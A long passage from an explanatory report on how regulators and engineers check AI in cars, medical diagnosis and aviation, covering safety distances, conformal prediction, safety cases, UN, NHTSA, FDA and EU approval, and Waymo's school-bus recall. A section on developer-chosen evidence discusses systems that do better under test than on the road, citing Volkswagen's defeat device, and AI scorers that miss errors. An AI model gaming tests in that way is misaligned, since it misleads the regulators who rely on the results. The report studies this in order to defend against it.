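| Extra distance from accelerating: ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Rear car while braking from 21 m/s: 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Front car while braking, subtracted: 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
| **Minimum safe distance** | **40.4 m** |

At this speed, 40.4 metres is a two-second gap, which is the rule of thumb many drivers learn. If the gap falls below this distance, the monitor limits acceleration during the response time and then makes the car brake at 4 m/s² or more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule will never hit the one in front if the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified versions of the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other.

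The proof does not depend on how the planning software works. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that RSS is more a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than a guide to driving safely. A manufacturer can therefore replace the planner with a new neural network without proving the rule again.

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumptions, however. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 58.8 metres, so it could pass the 40.4-metre check and still crash. If the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, the rear car needs 65.4 metres. Engineers could plan for that by treating every car ahead as stationary, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic would then not flow normally. They want regulators to set the assumed values. The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions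 that safety models need to make about other road users but does not specify the numbers.

RSS is meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not guarantee that the car will avoid every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop surrounding cars from hitting it.

Proof software can also examine a network that directly controls a car's speed. The 2026 competition included 50 properties to check for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them and found counterexamples to the other 16.

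### When perception misses the car ahead

The distance formula needs the speed and position of the car in front, which normally come from the perception software. Suppose the two cars are 40.4 metres apart and the perception software never reports the front car. The monitor has nothing to put into the formula, so it correctly follows its rule, treats the lane as empty and approves the plan to continue at 20 metres a second. The front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25 metres. The rear car covers the 65.4 metres to the stationary car in 3.3 seconds and hits it at full speed.

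A wrong label or position can have the same effect. If the software reports the bag with the brick inside as empty, a monitor that allows cars to drive over bags will not brake. After the Cruise collision, the software placed the injured woman beside the car instead of underneath it, so a monitor that used that position might also have let the car move.

One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent systems for detecting each object, such as cameras and radar. If each system misses one object in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one object in 100 million. But if fog or an unusual shape causes the second system to miss 1% of the objects the first one missed, both will miss one in a million. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the two systems fail together on real roads.

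A monitor could also brake for anything that might be solid, without trying to identify it. This would stop the car for the brick, but also for many empty bags, and each unnecessary stop risks a collision from behind.

### Conformal prediction for diagnosis

No formula like the one for following distance can check a diagnosis. But a diagnostic system can list several possible answers when the evidence is unclear, and pass those cases to a doctor. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the list so that it contains the true diagnosis at a chosen average rate, such as 90%. It works as follows:

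1. Researchers collect cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training, say 99 of them. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each case, they calculate 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high number means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis for which 1 − p is at most 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

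Suppose the model gives a skin lesion a 70% probability of being a harmless mole, 22% of being a melanoma and 8% of being something else. The list contains both the mole and the melanoma, so a doctor has a reason to take a biopsy. If the probability of a harmless mole were 95%, the list would contain only the mole.

The 90% figure comes from an argument about ranking. If the new patient resembles the calibration cases, that patient's number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It will be among the lowest 90 in 90% of cases, and the list will then include the true diagnosis. The argument works for any model, however complex, but a poor model will tend to produce lists too long to be much use.

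The assumption that new patients resemble the calibration cases can easily fail when a system moves to another hospital. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four versions of the method on pancreatic cancer samples from a different group of patients. The lists were meant to contain the true subtype in 95% of cases but did so in only 78% to 85%, even though some versions were designed to correct for the difference between the groups. By contrast, *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports 94.2% for the same target.

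Conformal prediction can still be useful when the assumption fails. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* describes a test on 789 lymphoma samples that differed measurably from the calibration data. The original model misclassified 129 of them, and the conformal method marked 112 of those as uncertain so an expert could review them. Whether this would help a hospital also depends on how many correct results the method marks as uncertain.

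Even when the assumption holds, the rate is only an average. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have mild disease and 100 have severe disease. If the lists contain the true diagnosis for 94% of the mild cases and 54% of the severe ones, they are right for 846 + 54 = 900 patients, exactly the guaranteed 90%. But they omit the true diagnosis for nearly half of the patients with severe disease. *Beyond Heuristics*, a study of the method in chemistry, warns of the same problem with groups of compounds.

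Researchers can calibrate each group separately, but they need enough cases in each one. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* examined severe disease separately, and one of its data sets had only 84 images of that grade. If the true rate were 90%, chance alone could move the measured rate by about 6 percentage points in either direction. Separate calibration also does not help with a group that nobody has defined, such as patients scanned on one faulty machine.

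These medical studies all used stored data, so they do not show how doctors would respond to a list of diagnoses. Clinics already use simpler monitors. IDx-DR, for example, checks the quality of each retinal photograph and gives no result if it is too poor. This check protects patients from some errors, but it cannot detect a wrong result from a clear photograph.

### Aviation's standards for machine learning

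Aviation has more functions that engineers can describe in numbers. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, supplied the verification competition with networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. One property to be checked is that the estimate stays within a stated range when the sensor readings are within given limits. Seven verifiers settled all 62 questions, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17.

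The industry still has no finished standard for certifying such networks. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, and SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as due in June 2027.

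EASA is writing its own rules in parallel. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present.

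Under EASA's approach, an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if the organisation fully verifies its output by other means. If the organisation relies on the output without such a check, EASA wants the tool to meet requirements that match the risk.

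## What regulators examine before approval

No proof or monitor covers everything that a car or a diagnostic system does, so regulators base their decisions on test results, documents and inspections. In automated driving, new international rules require the developer to present this material as a safety case. For medical devices in the US, regulators usually ask whether a new product is as safe and effective as one already on sale.

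### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The top claim of its safety case is that the cars are acceptably safe there. The company divides this claim into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence. The table uses invented figures to show part of the argument about solid objects in the road.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Where an assessor can attack |
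|---|---|---|
| A car meets a solid object in its lane about once every 100,000 miles | Reports from test drivers over 10 million miles | Drivers may not report objects that they steer around without thinking |
| The software fails to recognise at most 1 in 1,000 of these objects | 3,000 tests with no misses | The test objects may be easier to recognise than real ones |
| After recognising an object, the car stops or steers around it safely | Track tests at 80 kilometres an hour | The track was dry and the tyres were new |
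| The taxis run the software that the company tested | Hash of the tested release | The company may update the software before the service opens |

The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from the same calculation as the figure for fatal crashes. With no misses in 3,000 tests, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3.0/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Together, the first two sub-claims imply that a car will miss a solid object at most once every 100 million miles.

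The conclusion could be wrong even if all the test results are accurate. If 2% of the solid objects on real roads are hidden in something soft, like the brick in the bag, and the software misses half of those, the miss rate is at least 1%. At that rate, a car would miss an object every 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 17 million miles a month, as Waymo's does, would miss one or two a month instead of about two a year.

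An assessor can find this fault by asking what the 3,000 objects were. A missing sub-claim is harder to notice. For example, the table has nothing about objects that fall from a lorry too close for the car to stop.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, addresses this problem with long lists of topics a safety case should cover. It does not prescribe particular tests or set a pass mark. An assessor independent of the design team checks the argument, but may work for the same company. The standard also calls for measurements after release that could show a claim was false. For the second sub-claim, the company could count how often a tyre loses pressure just after a car drives over something it labelled a bag.

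In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. People who write a safety case know what conclusion they need to reach, so an assessor has to look for evidence against that conclusion.

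### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026. They cover vehicles including cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the working group, told the forum that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring. The table draws mainly on Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and on UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* for test credibility.

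| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Maintain audited procedures for managing risks throughout the system's life, including at suppliers | A company can follow good procedures and still build a faulty car |
| Test credibility | Show that simulators and other test environments are realistic enough | A simulator may be accurate only in the conditions the company checked |
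| Safety case | Argue from simulation, track tests and road tests that the system poses no unreasonable risk | The argument may leave out a hazard |
| Human benchmark | Show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" | Manufacturers can interpret this differently |
| Reporting in service | Report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year | The manufacturer writes the reports |
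| No learning in use | Prevent cars from changing their own driving behaviour on the road | The manufacturer can still introduce faults through updates |

The human benchmark is stricter than the average driver's crash rate. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance asking manufacturers to explain how they turn this benchmark into a test. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would allow them to compare the car with a reference driver or with the way careful drivers behave.

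In a reference-driver test, engineers simulate how a model driver would respond in each situation and check that the car avoids every crash the model driver would avoid. The result depends on the model driver's abilities. At 80 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 69 metres to stop. This driver would hit an object that first became visible at 60 metres, so the car could hit it too and still pass. A driver who reacts in 1 second needs only about 57 metres, so the same crash would count as a failure. A behaviour-based test might instead check whether the car slows down beside parked vehicles, as a careful driver would.

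The limit on learning keeps the test evidence relevant to the cars in use. If every car in a fleet of 1,000 adjusted its own model, the fleet would soon have 1,000 slightly different models, none of which the manufacturer had tested. Manufacturers can still retrain a model centrally and send it to the fleet as an update.

In the EU, Japan and South Korea, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority usually relies on a technical service, a specialist organisation it appoints to test vehicles and inspect documents. Under the earlier UN rules on automated lane keeping, the manufacturer can keep confidential design analyses on its own premises but must let the assessors inspect them there. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also provide for the authority to run its own tests on tracks or public roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal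 for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance meant to help authorities and inspection bodies apply the new UN rules consistently.

Countries that use this system recognise each other's approvals, so a careless assessment in one can affect many others. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK's delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A receiving country may therefore have nobody qualified to challenge the safety case.

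No authority has approved a car under Regulation 185, which has not yet taken effect. China is writing its own rules, based on the draft Global Technical Regulation but with more detailed requirements.

### Self-certification and the Cybercab

The US does not approve cars before sale. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to comply. The standards cover features such as brakes, mirrors, lights and crash protection, but not how well an automated system drives.

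On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met all applicable federal safety standards. On the day the rides began, NHTSA opened an investigation into the process and data behind the certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

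One federal safety standard requires a foot control for the brakes, which Tesla's Cybercab doesn't have. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests on 10 September and required answers under oath. The agency also asked about mirrors, about turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and about whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October, but its public response is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. As of 6 November, NHTSA had announced no finding. An earlier Tesla response, in another investigation, also has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

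Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that self-certification is the normal procedure, not a shortcut Tesla invented. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only a computer can drive, but the existing standard remains in force until the agency finishes changing it.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, self-certified a car without manual controls in 2022, and in December 2024 NHTSA reported several apparent violations, according to Asianet Newsable's *US regulator grants exemption for Zoox vehicles to be on road* (2025). Zoox later applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards, which NHTSA granted in July 2026 for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Tesla has not applied for an exemption, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that the limit on vehicle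 numbers would conflict with Elon Musk's plan to build millions of Cybercabs.

To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find that the Zoox car was at least as safe overall as a car that met the standards. For example, it could ask whether the car stops in as short a distance as one with a brake pedal. The Axios article *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that there are no performance requirements for a system that replaces the driver, and that it cannot demand better performance when deciding on an exemption.

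If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, it will have established that the Cybercab meets standards for things like brakes and mirrors, but it will not have tested whether the car stops for a child or a brick. A rejection would not show that the car drives badly either. NHTSA deals with driving behaviour separately, usually after someone reports a problem. In October 2026 it began reviewing a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three links to video footage.

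The exemption gave NHTSA some control over how Zoox uses its cars. According to NHTSA, Zoox needs operational authorisations, which the agency may expand as the driving system matures. NHTSA expects that such exemptions may become unnecessary once it has updated its standards. The update would remove requirements that make little sense for a car without a driver, but if exemptions are no longer needed, the conditions attached to them would also disappear. NHTSA is working with a consortium linked to SAE on the first performance standards for automated vehicles, which Axios reports could take three years. For a time, the US may have fewer conditions on these cars and still no federal test of how they drive.

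### Clearing a device by comparison

The FDA reviews most diagnostic AI systems before sale. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices. On this route, the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences do not raise new kinds of safety questions.

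This saves a developer from proving everything again, and often from running a clinical trial. But small losses can accumulate if each device becomes the predicate for the next. If the first device finds 90% of cancers and each successor finds 2 percentage points fewer, the fifth successor will find only 80%, even though no reviewer accepted a drop of more than 2 points. This decline is not inevitable, since new versions often improve on old ones. Reviewers can avoid the risk by also setting a fixed minimum for performance against the reference standard.

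A new kind of device has no predicate, so IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, came to market through a separate route called De Novo. It could then serve as a predicate, and in 2020 the FDA cleared a competing system, EyeArt, by comparison with it.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Comparison is harder for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A mammography system takes a set of images and returns a score, but a medical chatbot may receive any question and may answer the same question differently each time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate devices that use generative AI.

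The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it does not describe the evidence the agency expects from developers. The FDA has not decided whether it has the legal authority for everything the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal policy could take several years.

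*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's concern that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test a representative sample. The FDA is considering testing a range of the device's skills and then observing it in realistic conditions, somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors.

The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Independence ranges from giving general information to recommending an action, acting under supervision, and acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, but advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, even though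 the device only provides information. A device that prescribes antibiotics without a doctor for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

A device for patients might rate higher because patients often cannot check its output. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that devices that take measurements or analyse signals may also rate higher, whoever uses them.

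Developers would start with benchmarking, running the finished product through large sets of test cases. The FDA lists ten skills to test, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when someone rephrases a question. A device that sends everyone to hospital would do badly on recognising emergencies, since unnecessary referrals also count as harm.

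Benchmarks cannot show how patients and clinicians will use the device, so the FDA also proposes clinical confirmation. The options, in increasing order of rigour, are testing the device on past patients' data, running it silently in a hospital, having it converse with actors trained to play patients, having clinicians review real cases, and conducting a prospective study. Low-risk devices might not need a prospective study. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She adds that the FDA's paper does not explain how developers should write a device's design requirements, which ought to come first.

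Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the FDA might compare a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. The median is the easier standard, since half of clinicians do at least as well. The people or AI model scoring the device's answers would have to be independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model.

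An AI scorer could make large tests much cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the device. Suppose a device gives 10,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the scorer misses half of the errors. The measured error rate will be 1% instead of 2%. If doctors also check a random 1,000 answers, they should find about 20 errors, including about 10 that the scorer passed, which is enough to reveal the problem. Checking only the answers that the scorer marked wrong would repeat the mistake of partial verification, because doctors would never see the errors it missed.

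### Less evidence before release

The paper's most controversial idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring. After release, developers could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release measures one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Its clients would benefit from the change, but the argument has some official support. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has acknowledged that tests on stored data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

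Patients would be exposed to serious errors while clinicians gathered the evidence. Suppose a developer expects serious errors in 0.5% of answers, but the true rate is 1%. Clinicians would need to review about 1,600 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 200 reviews a week, this would take eight weeks. If the device gave 10,000 answers a week, patients would receive about 400 more serious errors than expected in that time. Clinicians could have reviewed 1,600 answers during a silent trial instead, before any patient relied on the device.

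A silent trial cannot detect problems that begin after release, so some monitoring is necessary anyway. The trade seems reasonable for advice about rashes, where most errors do little harm, but much less reasonable for stroke treatment. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

### Who should do the checking

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the companies that make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

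Business groups are more concerned about who sets the tests. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies instead of alone. It wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and objects to broad claims of "competency" because they could imply that a device has general, human-like ability. It also objects to treating every device for patients as riskier, arguing that a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment differs from one that recommends changing a medicine immediately.

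The provider groups are probably right that developers should supply the main evidence. A developer has the engineers, the test data and control over the product, while a clinician with one patient has little chance of detecting a subtle error. But developers cannot do all the checking, because a device's performance varies between hospitals. Epic's sepsis model needed very different alarm thresholds at Michigan and Emory, and nobody could have known this without those hospitals' records. Hospitals therefore have to provide data on patient outcomes and test the device locally, and smaller ones may need the developer to pay for that work.

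A device company may also know little about the model inside its own product, because it often buys access to one from an AI developer. The FDA suggests that AI developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about a model's design, training data and known failures, which device companies could refer to in their applications. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that AI developers have little incentive to do this. The device company would still have to test the finished product.

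### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. For most diagnostic AI, the assessment will be part of the existing review of medical devices. A notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to certify products, examines the manufacturer's documents and quality system. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

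Under the Act as adopted in 2024, notified bodies can examine the data used to train and test a system, and they must run their own tests if they are not satisfied with the manufacturer's. They can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only when every other reasonable way of checking has failed. Like the Act's logging rules, these requirements will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, unless the European Commission's proposal to stop applying them directly to medical devices becomes law first.

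Cars go through vehicle approval instead, and the AI Act requires the Commission only to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules. According to the Council of the EU, EU vehicle law incorporates UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to adopt Regulation 185 soon, so that regulation will probably affect the approval of driverless cars much more than the AI Act.

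### Evidence chosen by the developer

Under all these systems, regulators mostly examine evidence that the developer chose and produced. This can mislead them even if every figure is true. Suppose a mammography system finds 85% of cancers on average, and its developer tests it on ten sets of images with 100 cancers each. By chance, the best of the ten results will typically be about 90%. If the developer submits only that test, the regulator will overestimate how many cancers the system finds.

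A developer could test a system on ten sets of cases and submit only the best result. Requiring developers to register every test before running it would take very little effort and would largely prevent this, because the regulator could then ask for the other nine results. Registration would not help if all ten sets contained unusually easy cases.

A stronger remedy is for an independent body to hold a secret test set. The FDA paper raises the possibility of shared benchmarks, which would also let reviewers compare products directly. But good test sets are expensive. To measure a sensitivity of 85% to within 3 percentage points, the body would need about 540 cancers. At the rates in the AI group of the Swedish trial, finding that many would require images from about 68,000 women, each with two years of follow-up. The body would also have to replace the images regularly, because developers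 learn something from every result and the images may leak into training data.

Regulators can also run their own tests under ordinary conditions. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars passed in the laboratory, but researchers measured far higher emissions on ordinary roads, and in 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million cars had the software. A driving system could also perform better in tests than on the road, without any intent to cheat, if engineers repeatedly adjusted it on the scenarios that assessors use. Unannounced tests on unfamiliar roads would help reveal this, but they require skilled staff and test vehicles, and they can find only fairly common faults. If a system handles 500 different situations without failing, regulators can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate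 in situations like those is below 0.6%.

Assessors may be reluctant to fail a company that can take its business elsewhere. Governments could instead assign assessors and pay them from a common fund. This would add little to the total cost, but companies might wait longer, since few people are qualified to assess these systems.

Publishing more of the evidence would let outsiders look for errors that the regulator missed. Companies can fairly object to releasing software designs or detailed test data that competitors could use. That objection is much weaker for a list of the safety standards that Tesla decided do not apply to the Cybercab.

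## Checking performance and software fixes after release

A regulator approves a system based on tests from a particular time and place, and that evidence becomes less relevant as the system or the conditions it operates in change. A hospital may start seeing older patients or replace its X-ray machines, a robotaxi company may expand to a city with snow, and a developer may update the software.

Changes in equipment can greatly affect an AI system's results. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, De Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI system on stored mammograms from a regional screening programme in the UK. At the threshold chosen in advance, the system would have recalled 48.3% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the programme had recalled. Choosing a new threshold for the site reduced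 the system's recall rate to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the X-ray machines also roughly tripled the system's recall rate, although nobody had changed the AI system.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in the cases a system receives or in what those cases mean. If x is an input, such as a scan, and y is the true answer, the chance of meeting a particular combination of the two is:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

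P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. Either can change without the other. The table also includes updates, which change the system rather than its surroundings.

| What changes | Medical example | Driving example | Can anyone detect it without the true answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new X-ray machine produces brighter images | Snow covers the lane markings | Usually, by comparing new inputs and outputs with earlier ones |
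| Link between inputs and truth | A new virus becomes the likeliest cause of a familiar shadow on the lungs | A new law makes drivers stop where they could once pass | Not from the inputs and outputs alone |
| The system | The developer retrains the model | An update changes how the car predicts traffic | Yes, by rerunning stored cases |

If only the link between images and correct answers changes, the images look the same as before and the system gives the same outputs, but more of those outputs are wrong. Staff may hear about a new virus or law from the news, but they need recent cases with known answers to measure its effect on the system's accuracy.

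A change in inputs is easier to detect but may do no harm. Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The images changed measurably when the pandemic began, but the tested model's accuracy stayed about the same. An alarm for changed inputs is therefore a reason to check some recent cases, but it does not prove that the system has become less accurate.

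### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, after an update, Waymo's cars began to drive past some of these buses.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that its software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before, so tests of earlier versions would not have revealed it.

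Waymo traced the earliest known case to 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta incident. NHTSA had only that report, but it thought there had very likely been other incidents because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

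In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, said it had recorded 19 school bus violations by the company's cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Public schools in Atlanta recorded another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

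By then Waymo had developed a fix. Its engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company installed new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new version no longer prioritized getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped. The district complained that five of the 19 violations occurred after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said updates were in place. Some cars ran the old software until 17 November, so those five violations do not show that the fix failed.

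Later violations are stronger evidence. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three after 17 November. One happened on 1 December, and the district told Reuters that this violation showed the changes "did not resolve the issue", according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It reported 12 citations linked to the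 fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

### A wrong answer from a remote operator

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction at about 7:55 a.m. and was the first vehicle to stop. Several human drivers then went past.

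The car sent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote operator in Novi, Michigan. The operator answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

The November fix was meant to keep the software from reversing a correct decision to stop. It could not have prevented this violation if the software treated the operator's answer as permission to go. Preventing that might require a second operator to confirm the answer, or a rule that the car stays stopped while its cameras detect an extended stop arm. The rule would be safer around children but would sometimes leave a car stuck behind a broken bus.

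### The investigation of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, which is nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, and that the agency will now investigate why.

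Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total number of incidents. It also quotes Waymo's reply that the company has made "significant improvements" and has had no citations since March.

Both accounts could be accurate. The incidents after the fix may have happened between November and March, and later changes may have stopped them. In that case, the November remedy was inadequate but the current software is much better.

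Waymo's statement can be compared with Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and the November announcement would have produced about 30 violations in that city alone. If Waymo's cars met as many buses as before, and the district recorded and cited violations as consistently, a count of zero would be strong evidence of a large improvement. The highest rate consistent with zero at 95% confidence would be 3.0/20, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of the earlier rate. But a citation requires someone to see the violation, identify the car and issue a ticket, so some violations may not have led to citations.

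NHTSA has announced no finding, and Faisal (2026), in *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum*, still described the investigation as pending in early December.

### How to test a fix

Engineers can start by replaying the logged failures, first with the old software, which should drive past the bus again, and then with the new software. If the old version does not fail, the replay has left out something that mattered, and a pass by the new version is weak evidence that the fix works. Once the new version behaves differently, the recording is no longer realistic, because the other drivers in it were reacting to how the old version drove. Engineers then need a simulator to work out what those drivers would have done.

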